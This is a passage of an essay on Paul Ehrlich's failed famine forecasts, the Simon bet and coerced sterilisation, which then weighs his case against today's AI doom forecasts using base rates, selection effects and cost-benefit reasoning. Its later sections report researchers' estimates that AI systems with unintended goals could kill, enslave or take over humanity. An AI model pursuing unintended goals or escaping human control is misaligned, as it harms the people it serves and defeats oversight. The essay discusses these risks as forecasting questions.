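The bet became a favourite story among people who think environmentalists exaggerate, as Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) notes. But Simon was lucky in which decade the bet covered. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) replayed the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 periods, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent. The actual bet fell in one of the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich.

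This result is less favourable to Ehrlich than it looks. The periods overlap, so a single long boom in metal prices counts many times. And an average rise of 10.5 per cent in ten years is only about 1 per cent a year, far less than one would expect if the metals were about to run out.

Human Progress, which shares Simon's outlook, repeated the exercise up to 2019 but divided prices by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers. On that measure Simon wins 54.2 per cent of the periods. Between 1900 and 2019 the price of the basket rose about 30-fold in dollars while pay rose about 236-fold, so the metals became far more affordable mainly because workers became richer. That supports Simon's optimism about living standards, but is weaker evidence on whether the metals themselves became scarce. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that prices show only how scarce resources are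 relative to one another. The bet is therefore weak evidence about natural limits, and much weaker evidence against Ehrlich than the fact that the famine he forecast did not happen.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, mostly on environmental conditions. The subjects included cropland and wild-caught fish per person, deaths from AIDS, and the gap between the richest and poorest tenth of humanity. Simon refused them all. He compared the offer to betting on the state of the running track, when he wanted to bet on the athletes' times.

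Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won the bets. The economist Bryan Caplan reports in Bet On It's *Truth Serum* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 after ten years and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. On later data, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three. Some of these were easy wins, since cropland per person is almost bound to fall when the population rises.

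Simon had said that he would rather bet on human welfare, and he would have won almost all of those bets, losing only on skin cancer. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, and people had more food. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that Simon's optimism was largely right. Their results also suggest that Ehrlich could predict environmental damage quite well when he chose his claims carefully, but was much worse at predicting how it would affect people.

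### Population control

Ehrlich told Playboy that governments should begin with persuasion, such as a presidential announcement that "no patriotic American family should have more than two children". If that failed, they should try financial rewards, then taxes, and finally legal limits. He hoped voluntary measures would be enough in the United States.

Ehrlich was harsher about India. *Ehrlich's anti-human legacy*, by the British science writer Matt Ridley, quotes him as calling the compulsory sterilisation of Indians with three or more children "coercion in a good cause". According to the journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Ehrlich wanted the United States to press for the sterilisations and to send helicopters and surgical instruments.

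India adopted mass sterilisation in the mid-1970s, under Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and her son Sanjay. In many states people had to be sterilised to get water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and teachers could expel pupils whose parents refused. Surgeons sterilised more than 8 million people. Smithsonian magazine dates all of these operations to 1975, but Demsas gives the more plausible date of 1976–77. China's one-child policy, which began around 1980, led to millions of forced sterilisations and possibly 100 million coerced abortions, according to Smithsonian. There were also abuses in Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and other countries, where health workers' pay depended on how many contraceptive coils they inserted.

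These programmes caused great suffering and may have done little to reduce births. Noahpinion notes that fertility in India was already falling slowly and that the sterilisation campaign made no visible difference to the trend. China's fertility had dropped steeply before the one-child policy and did not fall much further until a decade later. Coercion therefore does not explain why the famine Ehrlich predicted did not happen.

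It is harder to say how far Ehrlich was responsible. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says Ehrlich's excessive emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. Smithsonian magazine says he contributed to a wave of alarm, which the World Bank, the United Nations Population Fund and private groups turned into funded programmes. Ridley says the World Bank refused Indira Gandhi loans in 1975 until she began sterilising people. Smith agrees that Western panic was part of the motive, but adds that India and China hardly needed American intellectuals to tell them they were struggling to feed their people. He thinks *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, was the more important book for China.

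None of this shows that either government acted because of *The Population Bomb*, and both had their own strong reasons. Ehrlich did not see himself as responsible for the abuses, and Smithsonian magazine accepts that he never advocated their brutality. But he had written that population control would require "many brutal and heartless decisions", and he had supported compulsory sterilisation in India, where it later happened.

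### The dispute after Ehrlich's death

Obituary writers in March 2026 agreed on Ehrlich's importance but on little else. The New York Times called his predictions "premature". Ridley answered that they were "radically, completely, spectacularly wrong", and already out of date when Ehrlich made them, because the new crops were spreading. Ridley's criticism of the famine forecast and of coercion is well founded, but he repeats the mistaken claim that Ehrlich expected American life expectancy to fall by 42 years.

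Ridley quotes Ehrlich's last notable defence of himself, from 2023. Ehrlich wrote that his work, including *The Population Bomb*, had always been peer-reviewed, so if he was always wrong, "so is science". He admitted to some mistakes but "no basic ones". Smith thinks the appeal to peer review makes matters worse, because it means a whole community of experts let the errors through.

Ehrlich's admirers focus on his general warning. *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich* (2026), collected by MAHB, an environmental group he founded, includes an essay calling him "early, not wrong". Another contributor says he was right about the relationship between a growing humanity and a finite planet, though not about every date. Sustainable Population Australia points to the 5 billion people added since 1968 as a sign that he was broadly correct. His critics cite the same increase as evidence against him, because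 he had said the world could not feed those people.

The argument revived on 18 November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called Ehrlich a "visionary". The conservative site Townhall criticised it on 1 December, in Bolt (2026), *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*. Two days later, Demsas objected that the tribute was mostly about butterflies, gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. The tribute also omitted Ehrlich's support for forced sterilisation.

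Demsas compared it with the journal's tribute to Stephen Hawking, who predicted in 1971 what would happen when two black holes merged. Physicists confirmed the prediction in 2025. She argued that a scientific journal should take equal interest in predictions that turned out to be false. Her complaint is fair, because Ehrlich was famous for his forecasts and a scientific assessment of his career should say whether they came true. Her title, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, goes too far, because his work on butterflies and plants was important and he was right about population growth.

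## What the case shows about AI doom forecasts

Sceptics about AI risk use Ehrlich to argue that forecasts of doom nearly always fail, that people who warn about AI reason as badly as he did, and that acting on a false alarm does great harm. Most of them cite *The Population Bomb* or stray quotations rather than "Eco-Catastrophe!". Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) names the book. It also quotes the line that most victims of the coming cataclysm have already been born. It gives no source, but the line probably comes from "Eco-Catastrophe!".

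### Base rates

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune. The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) replied that readers had heard countless such predictions before. It grouped Coxon with Jimmy Carter, who warned in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves within about a decade, and with Ehrlich, citing the unconfirmed quotation about 100 to 200 million deaths a year. The top of the editorial gives Coxon's words as "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", which drops the "could" and omits that he was describing other people's beliefs, although the editorial quotes him correctly further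 down.

The editorial relies on a base rate, the share of past cases that turned out a certain way. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case and call the set of past cases the reference class.

Suppose someone collects 20 forecasts of doom and finds that all 20 failed. That record would not justify giving the next one no chance at all, because 20 failures in a row are quite likely even if one such forecast in 50 comes true. Laplace's rule of succession allows for this by giving the next case a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) when *s* out of *n* past cases came true. The formula assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before any cases were examined. With no successes in 20, it gives 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

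Evidence about the new case then changes the estimate. The size of the change depends on the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 1/22 means odds of 1 to 21. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 turns those odds into 10 to 21, a probability of 10/31, or about 32 per cent. Someone can therefore accept the sceptics' whole list of failures and still take the warning very seriously if there is good evidence about AI itself.

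Removing Ehrlich's failure from the list of 20 raises the starting estimate only from 4.5 to 4.8 per cent. His claims about India, famine and the world death rate should count as one failure, since they all depended on the belief that food would run short.

The choice of reference class matters much more, as these invented figures show.

| Reference class | Failed | Came true | Base rate | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 |
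|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of mass death | 20 | 0 | 4.5% | 32% |
| All prophecies of the end of the world | 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 9% |
| Expert warnings of serious harm | 20 | 5 | 22% | 74% |

Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote a well-known AI forecast, attacked the argument from past failures in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who said that fears about AI must be wrong because earlier generations had wrongly feared coffee. The essay mentions overpopulation but doesn't name Ehrlich. Alexander pointed out that people had worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He argued that anyone who appeals to history would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubted that anyone had done so. He admitted that his own side makes the same mistake when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford,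 who dismissed nuclear chain reactions just before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

Alexander is right that one failed warning proves almost nothing, especially if someone picked it because it failed. But a fair sample of 20 failures would be real evidence. His examples also cover a broad range of harmful things, and a sceptic can reasonably object that the cigarette example is weak evidence about forecasts that civilisation will end.

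Even if people agreed on which forecasts to compare, they would disagree about which ones failed. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, the British politician Stanley Baldwin said in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers destroyed whole cities in that war, but civilisation survived. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists "the population bomb" among catastrophes that never occurred. It also criticises a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, noting that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. Others might well count that prediction as a good warning.

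A forecaster's bad record counts most against that forecaster's own later predictions. In 2018 Ehrlich was still calling the collapse of civilisation within decades a "near certainty". Steven Novella replied in *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) that the earlier failure did not prove Ehrlich wrong this time, but was a reason for scepticism because he might be relying on the same false premises. Researchers who worry about AI don't need Ehrlich's premises about food, so his record is much weaker evidence against them.

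Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay makes a more careful sceptical case. He argues that since the First World War the public has steadily wanted stories in which technology destroys civilisation. Intellectuals describe an extreme but possible disaster, popularisers say it will happen within a decade or two, and most people lose interest after twenty or thirty years. If this is right, widespread alarm is weak evidence of danger, because it would be almost as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. This objection applies less to evidence about what AI systems can do, and Landau-Taylor agrees that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

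### Observation selection effects

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to know it had been right. The record would therefore contain only failures, whether such forecasts were usually foolish or often nearly right. This bias is called an observation selection effect. On this view, the long list of failed extinction forecasts provides no reassurance.

Critics reply that survival is still evidence. A bridge might be either sound or so weak that it collapses on one crossing in six, killing whoever is on it. Someone who has crossed it 20 times should conclude that it is probably sound, because the chance of surviving 20 crossings of the weak bridge is only about 1 in 38. This holds even though a dead traveller could not have done the calculation. Frequent deadly risks should also produce many near misses, which people would survive to observe.

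The critics seem right about the bridge, but their argument gives little reassurance about AI. Humanity's survival so far is evidence that the dangers it has already faced many times are unlikely to wipe it out. It is little evidence about machines more capable than people, because nobody has yet lived alongside any.

None of this helps defend Ehrlich's forecast, which failed. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions would have survived to record it.

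### The comparison of methods

Pessimists Archive published its comparison in the same week that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for many years, wrote in Time that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The newsletter sets his words beside Ehrlich's and calls both men fatalists who think there is nothing to do but wait for death, which is unfair to Yudkowsky. He evidently has not given up, since he wants governments to track AI chips and bomb rogue data centres, as Pessimists Archive itself complains in the same article. His forecast also applies only if somebody builds such an AI, so the years that pass before then cannot refute it.

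In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argues that Ehrlich's rough calculations, and then the computer model in *The Limits to Growth*, relied on how quickly exponential growth produces alarming numbers. He thinks AI forecasters do the same with better charts, which give their guesses an "illusory objectivity".

Countermeasures slowed the trend that Ehrlich extrapolated. Progress in AI could slow too, if chips, electricity or money run short. But AI can also speed up the research that improves it. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Progress that accelerates in this way may still reach a limit, but Ehrlich's mistake about wheat does not show where that limit is.

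Recht's own account of the AI industry weakens his comparison with Ehrlich. He calls scenarios of superhuman AI "design documents, not forecasts", because companies are spending trillions of dollars to make them come true. In the 1960s, governments and plant breeders were spending money to prevent the famine Ehrlich predicted. If Recht is right about the companies, their spending makes rapid AI progress more likely.

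The other complaint is that prophets of doom never say when they would admit to being wrong. Pessimists Archive quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people conclude that the reason for expecting the end was wrong. It predicts that Yudkowsky will never give a date. Palladium notes that he does refuse to name dates, so the complaint is fair as far as the public's ability to check his forecast is concerned.

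Others are more specific. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, treats loss of human control in 2028 as the most likely course of events. It also says that if humanity reaches 2050 without handing the planet over to AI or causing some other huge disaster, it is "pretty likely to be in the clear". 2050 is a long way off, but Ehrlich never gave a date after which humanity would probably be safe.

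### Forecasts with probabilities

"Eco-Catastrophe!" can be cited in response to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with two endings. The two works are similar in form, and 2027 could become as notorious a date as 1979. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they gave probabilities outside the story. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI. Their medians, the years by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2032.

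The gap between the two dates comes partly from how people write scenarios. An author who always chooses the most plausible next step leaves out wars, scandals and new laws, even though at least one such surprise is very likely. Most surprises cause delay, so events in the scenario happen too early. The MIRI essay predicted that readers would later mock the scenario for this reason.

The forecasters have also graded their own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Meanwhile their expected dates came closer, with Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moving from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

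In November, after METR's estimate, the same group changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also said their model had been wrong. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance to AI speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied.

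These authors published their error and looked for its cause, which is much better practice than Ehrlich's insistence in 2023 that he had made no basic mistakes. Revising a forecast doesn't make it accurate, though, and a model that gave a 4 per cent chance to something that happened within three months was not a good guide. Landau-Taylor objects that careful qualifications also protect forecasters from ever being publicly wrong. A single forecast of 35 to 65 per cent is compatible with either outcome, but readers can score a long series of such forecasts, because about half of the events given a 50 per cent chance should happen.

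### Capability and catastrophe

In 2023 Pessimists Archive criticised Yudkowsky for assuming that a superhuman system was "anywhere close to being built". AI capabilities have kept rising since then, and AI now does enough research at one leading company to speed up that company's progress. Yudkowsky's side was closer to the truth about how fast the technology would improve.

A forecast that is right about AI's capabilities may still be wrong about catastrophe. A forecast of capability is about what AI will be able to do, and researchers can check it within months against tests and companies' results. A forecast of catastrophe adds that the systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, that people will fail to stop them, and that the result will be disastrous. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris,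 who gives maybe a 20 per cent chance that within a year AI with such unintended goals will have killed or enslaved people or otherwise made normal life impossible. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), another safety researcher, Paul Christiano, says that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

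Ehrlich was right about population growth but wrong about what it would do to people. Someone can likewise accept every forecast of AI capability and still doubt that catastrophe will follow, but they need to say what will prevent it. In Ehrlich's time, high-yield wheat did, and farmers were already growing it when he wrote. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to make an automated researcher safe, so in their view no comparable safeguard is ready yet.

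Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to score, but years without a catastrophe are still evidence against them. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance of disaster every year for ten years. If they are right, the chance of ten years without a disaster is only about 11 per cent, so a decade without one should make them much less confident. A single year without a disaster would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

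A warning that something may happen now is different from a prediction that it will. Alexander illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten with people testing an unknown drug. A cautious friend warns them that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, then 250, then 500, and each dose turns out harmless. They decide the friend is a fraud, take 1,000 milligrams and die. The friend was never wrong, because "may be unsafe" was true each time.

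The drug example works only if there is some reason to think the drug is dangerous at high doses. Otherwise the friend could give the same warning about a harmless drug forever. The example helps people who warned that each new AI model *might* be dangerous, provided they can explain why the risk grows with capability, but it doesn't help Ehrlich, because he wrote that hundreds of millions of people *would* starve.

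### The cost of a false alarm

Pessimists Archive also argues that fear of AI would do harm even if it proved unfounded, as fear of overpopulation did when it encouraged forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Writing about an open letter that called for a six-month halt in training powerful AI systems, it says the halt would kill people by delaying medicines that AI could help to discover.

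The usual reply is that ignoring a true warning would be far worse, since people can restart research after a false alarm but cannot recover from extinction. That is a strong argument, but it doesn't justify every precaution. A measure is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk the measure removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of the measure. Suppose the loss is 100 times the cost. If the measure halves the risk, it is worth taking whenever the probability is above 2 per cent. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the probability has to be above 10 per cent.

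Coerced sterilisation would fail this test even if Ehrlich's forecast had been right. It caused enormous suffering, and *r* was close to zero because the drop in births would have come too late to help. Breeding better wheat passes easily, because the extra food was valuable whether or not a famine was coming. The harm done in India is therefore a good reason to reject cruel or useless measures, but not to ignore warnings in general.

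The proposals for AI also differ from one another. A six-month halt in training new models would let people keep using existing ones to look for medicines, and governments could end it if it proved unnecessary. A halt of many years would mean giving up far more. Bombing a data centre could start a war, so it would need much stronger evidence than a short pause would.

Another difficulty is that if *L* is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Nobody could then dismiss any forecaster of doom, however bad their record. Alexander admits that nobody has a good theory of where such reasoning stops being sensible. But Shlegeris and Hubinger give much higher estimates, of 10 or 20 per cent. If these are even roughly right, an effective precaution would be worth a great deal, and the disagreement is about whether the estimates are right and which precautions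 would work.

A successful precaution can also look like a false alarm afterwards. Novella gives the example of the Y2K bug, a flaw in how older computers stored dates. Programmers had spent years fixing the problem, but when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, some people concluded that the warnings had been silly. Ehrlich can't claim that his warnings prevented the famine, because the work that prevented it began without him.

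Forlini complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious and didn't say what to do. Other people who expect danger soon are more specific about what to do. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano wants a pause until safety and security are much better.
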